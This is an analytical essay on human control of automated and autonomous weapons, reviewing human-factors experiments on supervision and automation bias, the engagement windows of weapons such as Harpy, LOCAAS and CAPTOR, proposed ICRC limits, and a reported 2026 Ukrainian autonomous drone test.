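1. A person controls a weapon only if she can notice a mistaken engagement, judge that it is mistaken and act in time to prevent it.
2. On-the-loop weapons work too fast for anyone to do all of this.
3. A weapon that nobody controls once it is active has the human out of the loop.

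If all three are true, "on the loop" is a reassuring name for "out of the loop".

Bode and Watts (2021) give the argument its most detailed support in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined four kinds of system that had shot down airliners or friendly military aircraft, including Patriot and the Vincennes's Aegis. They concluded that automation had left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They argue that control is meaningful only if operators can abort an attack, understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, know what is happening around it, and can question its choices. The tactical director in 2003 had an abort button but lacked at least the required understanding of the system.

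Bode and Watts also worry about the political effect of air defence systems, which at least 89 militaries use. They argue that decades of routine use have quietly led governments to accept a small human role as appropriate, while diplomats negotiate what the human role should be.

Bode and Watts's catalogue is good evidence that such automation is widespread. Their case studies are weaker evidence about how often supervision fails, because they chose systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft, and successful vetoes are rarely reported. The Vincennes case suggests that some of the problems they describe also occur with weapons that do not fire by themselves.

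Hawley reaches a similar conclusion from inside the Army. He calls an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system" and writes that officials claim human control when they have little more than "a warm body" at the console. He doubts that training can fully solve this, because people are bad at staying alert through long quiet periods and at taking over suddenly.

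Human Rights Watch makes a narrower claim. It counts on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous only when supervision is very limited, so it allows that supervision can work. In support, it cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons but thought an override would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". However, the organisation does not treat speed as decisive, since it was willing to exempt C-RAM even though its operator has only half a second to veto.

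### Where the argument fails

One reply is that people can have some control over a weapon without preventing each mistaken engagement, because halting it limits the total damage. A factory manager who shuts down a faulty machine after four bad parts has some control over it, although she could not have prevented those four. This reply works if mistakes repeat and each does limited harm, as when a base-defence gun wastes ammunition on birds, but a halt comes too late if the first mistake kills 290 people or the attack is over before anyone notices an error.

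Others reply that supervisors choose when to enable the automatic mode. The captain, for example, checked for friendly aircraft and then switched the gun to automatic for ten minutes. According to The Strategist, the Dutch government took a version of this view, arguing that people can exercise meaningful control in a "wider loop" by setting the targeting criteria. An essay in War on the Rocks also emphasises the human judgment involved in authorising force before a weapon is deployed. Bode and Watts, however, consider the interaction between operator and machine at the moment of use decisive.

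Choosing a weapon's mode gives a person less control over it the longer the mode stays on. A captain can be confident that the sky will stay empty for ten minutes, but Patriot crews in 2003 ran a largely automatic system through weeks of heavy friendly air traffic. The officer whose order released the missile at the F/A-18 was not thinking about the mode.

Another reply, which draws on Scharre and Horowitz's treatment of these weapons as a defensive middle ground, is that defensive settings are predictable. A small, fast object heading straight for a warship is very likely to be a missile, so the crew can know in advance what the gun will do and seldom needs to intervene. But this predictability comes from the empty surroundings, not from the weapon's defensive role. Safeguard's designers could make the same assumption at the edge of space, but Patriot's users could not make it over Iraq,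 even though they were also on the defensive.

Predictability and a careful choice of mode would be just as valuable on a gun with no stop button. They can justify using an automatic weapon, but they do not show that the person at the console adds anything. Showing that requires a situation in which the operator's veto or halt can affect the outcome.

| Setting | What the operator can do | Where the argument fails |
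|---|---|---|
| Targets arrive slowly, and each check finishes before the weapon fires | Veto single shots | The weapon is not too fast for her |
| Many targets arrive quickly, and each mistake does limited harm | Halt the weapon after the first few errors | Control need not mean preventing every mistake |
| The captain enables the mode briefly over empty sea, and each engagement takes seconds | Almost nothing once the mode is on | It does not fail for the operator, but the captain exercised control earlier |
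| The mode stays on for weeks amid friendly aircraft, and one mistake can kill a crew | Very little | It does not fail |

In the last setting, an operator who cannot end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs lacks the power that the Pentagon's definition of a supervised weapon requires. If the cause is the weapon's design and not just poor crew training, the weapon should lose its exemption from review by the three senior officials.

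Another essay in War on the Rocks accepts that human control is sometimes an illusion, but takes this as a reason to look for safety elsewhere. It argues that at the speed of ship defence, a human in the loop can do worse than no human at all, and that insisting on one may distract from better remedies. For Patriot, the Defense Science Board recommended two such remedies. It urged the Pentagon to repair the system by which aircraft identify themselves as friends, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and to give returning aircraft safe corridors.

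## What experiments show about people who approve or supervise

The officer whose order released a Patriot missile at an American jet in 2003 had authority over the launchers, but he did not know, or had forgotten, which mode the computer was in. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, would say he was out of the loop, their phrase for someone who is formally in charge of an automated system but has lost track of what it is doing or lost the skill to take over. In weapons policy, the same phrase means that nobody has the power to intervene. A sailor with a working stop button therefore counts as on the loop in weapons policy, even if researchers would say he is out of it.

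In 1992, for example, an Airbus A320 hit high ground while approaching Strasbourg. Slides by SA Technologies, the consultancy of the engineer Mica Endsley, suggest that the crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed, that rate is about four times as fast as a 3.3-degree descent. The pilots could have overridden the autopilot at any moment, but they apparently did not know they needed to.

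People who only monitor automation are slower and worse at taking over when it fails, which is known as the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) class supervisory control and monitoring as forms of out-of-the-loop performance. By their usage, a person who supervises a weapon from "on the loop" is already partly out of the loop.

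### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. She argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much of their work as they can. But designers can automate only what they know how to specify, so the operator must watch the machine and handle whatever is left, which tends to be the rare and difficult cases.

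Automation also removes the practice that would prepare the operator for those cases. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a year monitoring may perform more like a beginner when she takes over. She usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, when the task demands more skill than normal. She also needs to know the current state of the plant, which people learn by running it. Bainbridge noted that operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a sailor beside an automatic gun may have five seconds to understand the situation.

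People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can reduce the need for constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. If designers installed a computer because it decides faster or uses more data than a person can, the operator has no good way to check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

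Some of this applies less to weapons, because when the gun makes a mistake the sailor can press the stop button and does not have to aim by hand. But she does need to be able to tell a helicopter from a missile on a radar display, and that skill also fades if the computer always does it for her. Regular practice in a simulator helps, provided the exercises include cases where the computer is wrong.

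### Taking over after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument in an experiment on car navigation. Participants chose routes with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend an option. The program later failed, and participants had to choose without it. The experiment compared five ways of sharing the decision between person and program, which happen to cover all three loop categories.

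| Condition | Who decided on the route | Equivalent for a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without help | In the loop |
| Decision support | The person, after seeing the program's recommendations | In the loop |
| Consent | The program, if the person agreed | In the loop |
| Monitoring | The program, unless the person vetoed its choice | On the loop |
| Full automation | The program alone | Out of the loop |

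After the automation failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually throughout. The delay was associated with poorer situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The full-automation group had perceived the basic information about as well as the manual group but understood it less. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because they had passively received answers instead of working them out. Giving people more control over the decision reduced the loss of situation awareness.

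A delay of a few seconds hardly matters to someone planning a drive, but it would matter to someone supervising a weapon. If she needs 6 seconds to check each target and the weapon fires 8 seconds after declaring one, 3 more seconds would make her too late to veto even the first. The experiment was easier than supervising a real weapon in one respect, because participants knew that the program had stopped working. A gun that misidentifies a jet as a missile keeps working normally, so its supervisor has to discover the failure before she can respond.

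Keeping a person involved in the choice may not be enough. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people run a simulated control task, with the work divided between person and machine in many different ways. Automating the execution of actions helped most while everything worked, but made recovery harder when the automation failed. In almost every modern weapon, including those with a human in the loop, a machine executes the attack.

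Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments of this kind in 2014. With more automation, people did better at routine work and generally found it less demanding, but they had poorer situation awareness and coped worse with failures. Both problems were most likely to appear when automation went from helping people interpret information to selecting an action for them.

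For weapons, the "in the loop" category includes both software that helps a person interpret information and software that selects an action. An analyst might approve a strike on a truck after software sharpens its image, or after software recommends the strike. Policy treats these cases alike because she approves the strike in both, but the pooled results suggest that she is more likely to miss an error when the software recommends the strike.

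The trade-off can still favour more automation. Suppose that it halves an operator's errors on routine targets from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but raises her errors from 20 to 60 per cent when the computer fails. If p is the share of targets on which it fails, more automation reduces the total number of errors when

0.01(1 − p) > 0.40p

which holds when p is below about 2.4 per cent. A computer that fails on one target in 100 would pass this test. But the calculation treats all errors as equally bad and assumes that the computer fails no more often in crowded airspace than in an empty sky.

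In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested professional nuclear operators in realistic plant simulators and did not find the trade-off expected from the pooled laboratory studies. Professionals know their plant, work in crews and follow rehearsed procedures, which could protect them when automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested their claim about failures.

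The dispute matters for weapons because military crews are also trained professionals. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, experiments on students may exaggerate the danger. But I would hesitate to extend their result to a Patriot battery. Plant operators usually have many instruments to compare and minutes or hours to act, while a Patriot crew has few independent sources of information and sometimes less than a minute.

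### Approval against veto

Researchers who study the control of several drones use the term "management by consent" for what policymakers call "in the loop", where the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. Their term for "on the loop" is "management by exception", where the machine acts unless the person vetoes the action. The two arrangements correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

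Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper compared both arrangements with manual control in 2002. Twelve people each controlled one, two or four simulated drones in a task that involved finding targets. The computer's advice was always right for some participants and right 95 per cent of the time for others, and the experimenters did not tell them which. People performed clearly better under management by consent than under either alternative. The comparison with manual control suggests that people did better when the computer took over part of the job and left them to approve its proposals.

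This is the closest laboratory evidence for preferring a human in the loop to a human on the loop, but it is limited. Cummings and Mitchell point out in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a later experiment by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference. They also object that both studies set one level of automation for all tasks, from steering to choosing what to do at a target, which made it hard to tell which task's automation had caused the effect.

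Cummings and Mitchell automated the drones' flying in every condition and varied only the computer's help with the mission. Their 12 participants, who included students, reserve officer cadets and serving military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy air defences. In three conditions, the person had to arm and fire the weapons. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired them itself, after giving the person up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Each participant completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13.

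Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target by text message. A participant who missed or forgot the message could destroy something that was no longer a target. This happened once in the quieter sessions and seven times in the busier ones, a statistically significant difference. Participants nominally had two chances to make the mistake in a quieter session and three in a busier one, so they made it on about 4 per cent and 19 per cent of those chances, respectively.

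The veto condition produced more of these mistakes than two of the three conditions in which people fired the weapons themselves. Cummings and Mitchell took this as evidence that people had become complacent, and they advised against management by exception where a wrong shot would have serious consequences. Their data do not support this explanation very well, because the fully manual condition also produced more mistakes than the same two conditions, the differences between conditions were not statistically significant, and each condition had only three participants. People in the veto condition also showed the best understanding of what was currently happening, probably because they had more time to look at the screen.

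The evidence for an effect of workload is more convincing. Under pressure, one participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes without noticing, and missed six targets. A supervisor with too many weapons may therefore do better by deliberately neglecting some of them. This is safe only if the neglected weapons hold their fire, and under management by exception they would go on firing.

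In this experiment, the condition closest to approval produced the worst overall scores in busy sessions, which seems to contradict the 2002 result. But the computer's advice was about the timetable. It highlighted periods when the participant might later be overloaded and suggested moving an attack. Participants became preoccupied with these predictions and requested so many delays that they added to their own work. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of a distracting display than about the value of approving each shot.

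### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, for example by approving a strike on a civilian truck that software has marked as a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine has not alerted them. Someone who approves targets mostly risks errors of commission, while a supervisor who fails to stop a gun from firing at a helicopter makes something closer to an error of omission. Experiments on bad advice therefore apply more directly to a human in the loop than to a human on the loop.

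Mary Cummings studied the first kind of error while helping to design controls for a new version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. Commanders wanted to redirect missiles in flight when a new target appeared, and a single strike could involve 128 missiles. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes an experiment in which 64 engineering students used a paper table of missiles and targets to pick the best missile for a new target. Each student did this once with a computer's ranking of three candidate missiles and once without it. Half of the students received a ranking that was wrong because it left out intelligence they had.

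The ranking made people faster, whether or not it was correct. It did not make them more accurate overall, and students who saw a wrong ranking chose the wrong missile significantly more often than students who saw a correct one. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledged that this did not prove that the wrong ranking caused the errors. Students with the wrong ranking also had to take an extra piece of intelligence into account, so their problem may have been harder. The designers were still cautious, and in the next prototype the computer listed every missile that could reach the target but did not recommend one.

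In a much larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, identified aircraft. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The experimenters described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

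People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI and trust it without knowing its limits.

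Changing an answer is an imperfect measure of bias, because it is the right thing to do when the advice is correct. In practice rounds without time pressure, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. Following the advice often led them to wrong answers because it was right only about half the time, whereas any military would want a recognition system to be far more accurate.

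Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from the earlier survey. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, against 52 per cent for the civilians. When AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see everything they needed, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. Cadets also paid more attention to testing, switching nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested.

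The gap may understate the cadets' advantage. People who start with the wrong answer already agree with the wrong advice, so it cannot mislead them, and the civilians probably started with the wrong answer more often.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from AI in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds. They call this algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of machines, and find it far more common than automation bias. I doubt that it was far more common, because their total of 516 cadet trials is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which makes about 519. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and the AI agreed, and keeping that answer was not a rejection of the advice.

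It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training in AI as the reason, but they could not test this directly, and neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice after controlling for the difference between the groups. The cadets were volunteers from one country in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries in 2022. Training does not remove the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes from a comparison of Airbus and Boeing that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

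In both aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An analyst reviewing targets usually sees the software's label first, which gives her less reason to form her own opinion. Designers could copy the experiments by hiding the label until she has recorded her own judgment of what the object is. That would slow her down but also show her commanders how often she and the software disagree.

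### From the laboratory to combat

Errors are much more common in experiments than in most fielded weapons. If a computer misidentified one track in 20,000 and each session contained 100 tracks, researchers would see an average of one error every 200 sessions, so they insert errors, and participants soon learn to expect them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera similarly found more automation bias when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Because their errors are more frequent, experiments probably overstate how well people would supervise a weapon that is nearly always right.

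Sessions are also short. Cummings and Mitchell's simulation ran at about four times real speed, so an attack lasting hours fitted into 30 minutes. Each participant did two sessions, an hour in total. This was a good way to study overload, but it removed the long quiet periods that worried Bainbridge.

Other differences could make real operators perform better or worse. The best participant in the drone experiment won $50, and the cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks. A soldier who might kill a friendly pilot has far stronger reasons to check, but also far stronger reasons to fire if she thinks the object may be a missile heading for her own battery. She has more training than the students and can ask the rest of her crew, though crew members who share one display may confirm each other's mistakes.

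Experimenters can compare similar people using different interfaces, which accident investigators cannot do. The most useful experiments would put serving crews in their own simulators for whole shifts, randomly assign some to approve engagements and others to veto them, and insert a friendly aircraft so rarely that the crews had stopped expecting one.

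## Human out of the loop and the bounded engagement window

Once a weapon with a human out of the loop is active, it selects its own targets and nobody can intervene, so an operator's alertness or training makes no difference. People can control the weapon only before they activate it.

People nearly always make some decisions before a human-out-of-the-loop weapon is launched, so "no human input" is rarely literally true. For example, before soldiers launch Harpy, a drone that attacks radars, planners decide where to send it and engineers decide which signals it will attack.

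These earlier choices set the engagement window, which is the period, area and class of target within which an activated weapon may attack without further human input. For example, the ship's gun at its third setting might be allowed, for ten minutes, to attack any small, fast object heading for the ship within a radius of 1.5 kilometres.

Engineers store the class of target in the weapon as its target profile, which is a stand-in for what the commander wants to hit. The commander may want to destroy air defence radars, but the weapon detects radio pulses of a certain type and will attack their source whether it is in an empty field or on the roof of an apartment block.

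Sensors and software determine the exact object, time and place of a strike after people have made their decisions. *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, notes on a UN draft by the British campaign group Article 36, treats this as the key feature of autonomous weapons.

### Four weapons and their windows

Harpy takes off from a ground vehicle, flies to its assigned area and circles until it detects a radar, then dives into the radar. Scharre writes in *Army of None* that Harpy can search for about two and a half hours and cover up to 500 kilometres. According to Saxon (2016) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, the last human decision is to launch it, and that decision is not a judgment about a particular target.

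Harpy's manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, disagrees. In an email of 29 June 2015, it told Saxon that acquiring a target always involved a "man-in-the-loop" and that its current systems had no loitering mode. Yet it advertised Harpy as loitering for many hours, "detecting and attacking emitting targets", and still called it an autonomous weapon on its website the day after the email. The company may have been thinking of the later Harop, which has a camera and a link to an operator. If it was counting the people who plan a Harpy mission, its claim would be true of every weapon and would not distinguish Harpy from any other.

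The American Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a small munition for finding mobile missile launchers, which had been very hard to hit in the 1991 Gulf War. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former deputy secretary of defense Robert Work, LOCAAS could fly 110 kilometres to a "kill box" of 160 square kilometres, search it and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. If the box was closer, the munition had enough fuel to search a larger one. The planned flight lasted about half an hour.

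LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Work says officials thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search became wider or longer. A data link would have let a person check each target, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to jam. Gubrud (2015) dates the cancellation to 2005 and also mentions legal concerns. Money may also have mattered. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, cites Scharre's point that commanders hesitate to spend an expensive munition on an area that may turn out to be empty.

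Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, has a much smaller engagement window. An aircraft's crew can fire it at one vehicle or into an area. In the area mode, the crew defines a box, and the missile turns on its radar to search when it arrives there. It destroys itself if it finds nothing that resembles an armoured vehicle. The New York Times reported in 2014 that Brimstone could distinguish tanks from cars and buses and hunt for targets in a chosen region without oversight. The flight takes a minute or two, so the crew may have seen the area very recently.

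CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was a mine that the US Navy introduced in 1979. A ship, submarine or aircraft laid it in deep water, where it could listen for submarines for months. When it detected a hostile one, it released a homing torpedo. CNAS rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low, because the mine did not target surface ships, no civilian vessels operated at that depth, and allied submarines knew where the minefields were.

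| Weapon | Duration | Area | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | About two and a half hours | Wide; up to 500 km of flight | Radars that are transmitting |
| LOCAAS (cancelled) | About half an hour | About 160 sq km, more at short range | Vehicles and launchers in its library |
| Brimstone, area mode | A minute or two | A box that the crew sets | Armoured vehicles |
| CAPTOR | Months | Water around a fixed mooring | Submarines with a hostile sound signature |

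The length of a weapon's engagement window matters less than what is likely to enter it. CAPTOR's window was by far the longest, but LOCAAS was the weapon that worried officials.

CAPTOR belongs in the comparison because no person chose which submarine it attacked once the crew had laid it and left. Some writers would leave it out. Scharre considers mines less autonomous because they cannot move to search for targets, while the military analyst T. X. Hammes calls them "essentially autonomous", as Deveraux reports. Whether a weapon can move does not affect its loop category, which depends on the role of the human.

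### When launching stops being a decision about a target

In Work's classification, a person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it. Gubrud objects that the Pentagon's directive doesn't specify how a person must choose a target. An operator could select one by type or description before the weapon starts to look, and then send it on what amounts to a hunting mission.

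A useful test is whether the weapon could hit something that fits its target profile and still hit the wrong thing. If a crew attacks eight tanks on a ridge and the missile hits a ninth tank several kilometres away, the crew would call that a mistake. If the crew had sent the missile to destroy any tank in a large area, hitting the ninth tank would count as a success. In the second case, the crew sets the rule for choosing targets and the missile selects the tank.

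By this test, the classification of Brimstone's area mode depends on what the crew knows when it sets the search area. If the crew has just watched a column of tanks and draws a tight box around them, it has made a decision about those tanks. It has made no such decision if it draws the same box because tanks often use the road, even though the missile behaves identically.

Harpy can also be aimed at a known radar, but its advantage over ordinary missiles is that it can search for radars when nobody knows where they are or when they will transmit. CAPTOR is the clearest case of a weapon deployed without a known target, because the submarine it would eventually sink might still have been in port when the crew laid the mine.

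The United States gave a different kind of example in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, which Deveraux quotes. In it, commanders confine an autonomous weapon to an enemy headquarters complex. The whole complex is a lawful target, so using the weapon there is like shelling the complex with artillery. Commanders who launch the weapon are therefore choosing a target, the complex itself. The argument does not extend to a 160-square-kilometre kill box in open country, where only a few objects are lawful targets and the weapon has to find them.

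The size of the area also makes a practical difference. The American CBU-105 bomb scatters 40 small warheads over an area of about 460 by 150 metres, and each warhead picks its own vehicle to attack. The Pentagon regards such a bomb as semi-autonomous because a person has chosen the group of vehicles to be attacked. LOCAAS's box was more than 2,000 times as large. A pilot can know roughly what is in an area the size of ten football pitches, but nobody can know this about an area the size of a city.

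### How errors accumulate during a search

A simple calculation shows why officials might worry about longer searches. Suppose that a munition flies at 150 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes and its sensor covers a strip 1 kilometre wide. If it never covers the same ground twice, it searches

150 × 1 × 0.5 = 75 square kilometres

Suppose also that each square kilometre contains an average of 0.2 civilian objects that look something like the target, such as lorries that resemble missile launchers. The munition will pass 15 of them. If its software wrongly accepts 2 per cent, the expected number of false matches, λ (lambda), is

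λ = 0.2 × 75 × 0.02 = 0.3

When errors are rare and independent, the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−λ)

which gives about 26 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly a fairly low error rate adds up.

| Search time | Area searched | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37.5 sq km | 0.15 | 14% |
| 30 minutes | 75 sq km | 0.3 | 26% |
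| 1 hour | 150 sq km | 0.6 | 45% |
| 2.5 hours | 375 sq km | 1.5 | 78% |

Harpy's flight time, given in the last row, does not measure its risk, because few civilian objects transmit like an air defence radar. A distinctive target profile like this can make a long search much safer.

The 26 per cent also assumes that the munition finds no real target. If one is somewhere along the route and the software is certain to recognise it, the search ends there. Averaged over every possible position of the target, the chance of hitting something else first is

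1 − (1 − e^(−λ))/λ

or about 14 per cent. The risk to bystanders is therefore nearly twice as high when the enemy has already left, and a commander working from an old sighting is the one most likely to send a munition to an area that the enemy has left.

Engineers can reduce false matches by setting the software to require a closer match, but it will then miss more real targets. Gubrud points out that if they required certainty, the weapon would never hit anything.

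The errors may not be independent either. If all 15 look-alikes are the same model of farm lorry, the software may get them all right or all wrong. If it always does one or the other, the chance of any false match falls to 2 per cent, but when it is wrong, a swarm with enough warheads could destroy all 15 lorries. Even with independent errors, ten munitions searching separate areas under the original assumptions would make three false matches on average, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

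The most important assumption is that the scene does not change after launch. Suppose 40 buses evacuating a town drive into the search area, and each bus is as likely as a lorry to be mistaken for a target. The area now contains 55 look-alikes, the expected number of false matches is 1.1, and the chance of at least one rises to 67 per cent. The commander's calculation was correct when he made it, but nobody can use the new information to stop the weapon.

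A mine stays in one place, so its risk to friendly submarines depends on how often they pass it. If one passed a CAPTOR mine every ten days and the mine mistook 2 per cent of them for enemies, the chance that it would attack at least one in six months would be about 30 per cent. Telling allies where the mines are reduces the number of passages, so CAPTOR could wait for months at what Work considers very low risk.

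### Early control or a guess about the future

American officials and defence writers tend to regard the window as human control exercised in advance. The 2023 directive requires weapons to complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions. Deveraux argues that people control autonomous weapons by designing them, giving them missions and deciding when and where to use them. He proposes a checklist on which staff would record flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact.

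Work similarly thinks the use of an autonomous weapon reflects appropriate human judgment if it follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. He considers direct control of every step impractical in combat. The lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) add in *Out of the loop* that people who want a ban underestimate how far the existing law of armed conflict would restrain these weapons.

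Critics answer that the commander is guessing about a scene he cannot see. After launch, civilians may enter the area or, as Outlook India notes, a person's status may change, as when a soldier surrenders. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that humanitarian law requires attackers to verify their targets. He argues that developers train the software to recognise a category, but nobody shows it the actual object it will attack. Gubrud would ban all weapons that seek general classes of target.

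In one of Deveraux's own examples, munitions circle over an enemy supply road with permission to attack any group of three or more vehicles. An aid convoy or a line of evacuation buses would fit that description. Deveraux would also have commanders set time limits and consider the situation on the road, and he expects the first such weapons to operate far from civilians. Those precautions help only as long as the commander's information about the road stays accurate.

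The commander's information about an area starts to age when somebody last observes it, which may be well before launch, so a short flight time does not guarantee that the information is current. If a drone photographs a road at noon and a munition begins a half-hour search at two o'clock, the commander is relying on a picture that will be two and a half hours old when the search ends.

The directive ties the window to what the commander intends, so its requirement is weaker than it may seem. A commander who intends a six-hour search over 500 square kilometres can meet it with a weapon that reliably stops after six hours and stays inside the boundary. Whether the commander knows enough about that area falls under the directive's general requirement for appropriate judgment and under the law of war.

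Early control is therefore most convincing when people can keep the wrong objects out of the window or have good reason to expect that none will enter. The Navy could do this with CAPTOR by warning its allies, and a commander could do it at a fenced headquarters that his own side has been watching. It is much harder over a large inhabited area. The Pentagon's decision on LOCAAS suggests that its officials did not think a time limit, a boundary and a target library were always enough.

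### Limits on the window

In 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC jointly proposed ways to keep autonomous weapons under human control. They recommended limiting the weapon's types of target, how long and over what area it operates, and its effects. They also suggested controlling the surroundings, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by setting up exclusion zones, barriers and warnings. Finally, they proposed human supervision, so that a person could intervene or switch the weapon off.

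The ICRC's 2021 position turned many of these ideas into proposals for binding law. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and those that target people. For the rest, it recommended a combination of limits:

- on targets, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks
- on duration, area and scale
- on situations, for example only where civilians are absent
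- on the human role, to ensure effective supervision and timely intervention.

If states made the last item compulsory in every case, no lawful weapon could have a human out of the loop. But the word "combination" is open to interpretation, so a government might defend a weapon like CAPTOR by pointing to its narrow target class and the absence of civilians. Neither proposal sets a maximum duration or area, which is reasonable because CAPTOR and LOCAAS differ so much on both.

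The limit on targets may do the most to reduce mistakes. Article 36 explains that narrowing the types of target can reduce the number of unintended objects that fit the profile, such as civilian vehicles that resemble military ones. In the calculation above, a profile that admitted only tracked vehicles might cut the look-alikes from 15 to one or two. Switches and self-destruct mechanisms can end an attack, but a munition set to destroy itself after 30 minutes can still hit a bus before then. Article 36 welcomes these mechanisms but warns against treating them as a solution in themselves.

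The ban on targeting people rests on a different argument. Whether someone is a combatant depends on context and can change in a moment, so the ICRC finds it hard to see how a weapon could lawfully select people by a fixed profile. A better sensor would not solve this, because a wounded soldier who has stopped fighting may look much like one lying down to fire. States have included several of the other limits in their draft rules under the CCW.

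### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in choosing the targets. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, who said that ten drones had attacked soldiers after their communications ended. Later accounts of his remarks suggest that the drones were deliberately operating on their own, not simply because jamming had cut their link. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a planned test in which a "Terminator mode" gave them full authority to select and attack targets.

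The Ukrainian news site Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that the ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then began searching an assigned stretch of the front. Their operators had no video and could not intervene. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware.

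If this is accurate, the human was out of the loop, and the boundary of the area largely determined who was targeted. The operators had apparently assumed that anyone the drones found there would be an enemy. That may have been reasonable on an active front line that most civilians had left, but it did not account for soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC's proposals would prohibit such a weapon no matter how small the area or how short the flight.

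The evidence for the test is thin. *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, an article from another Ukrainian outlet, Glavnoe, reports Kokhanovskyy as saying that he was not present. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Nobody recorded the attack, and the reported result, a couple of soldiers and one truck, comes from piloted drones that inspected the area afterwards. The inspection could have found bodies and wreckage, but on a heavily shelled front it would be hard to prove which weapon was responsible. It also could not have shown what the ten drones flew over without attacking.

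The date of the test is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal places it in mid-2024, while Glavnoe says it took place during counteroffensive operations. Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, but Kokhanovskyy may have meant a smaller local attack.

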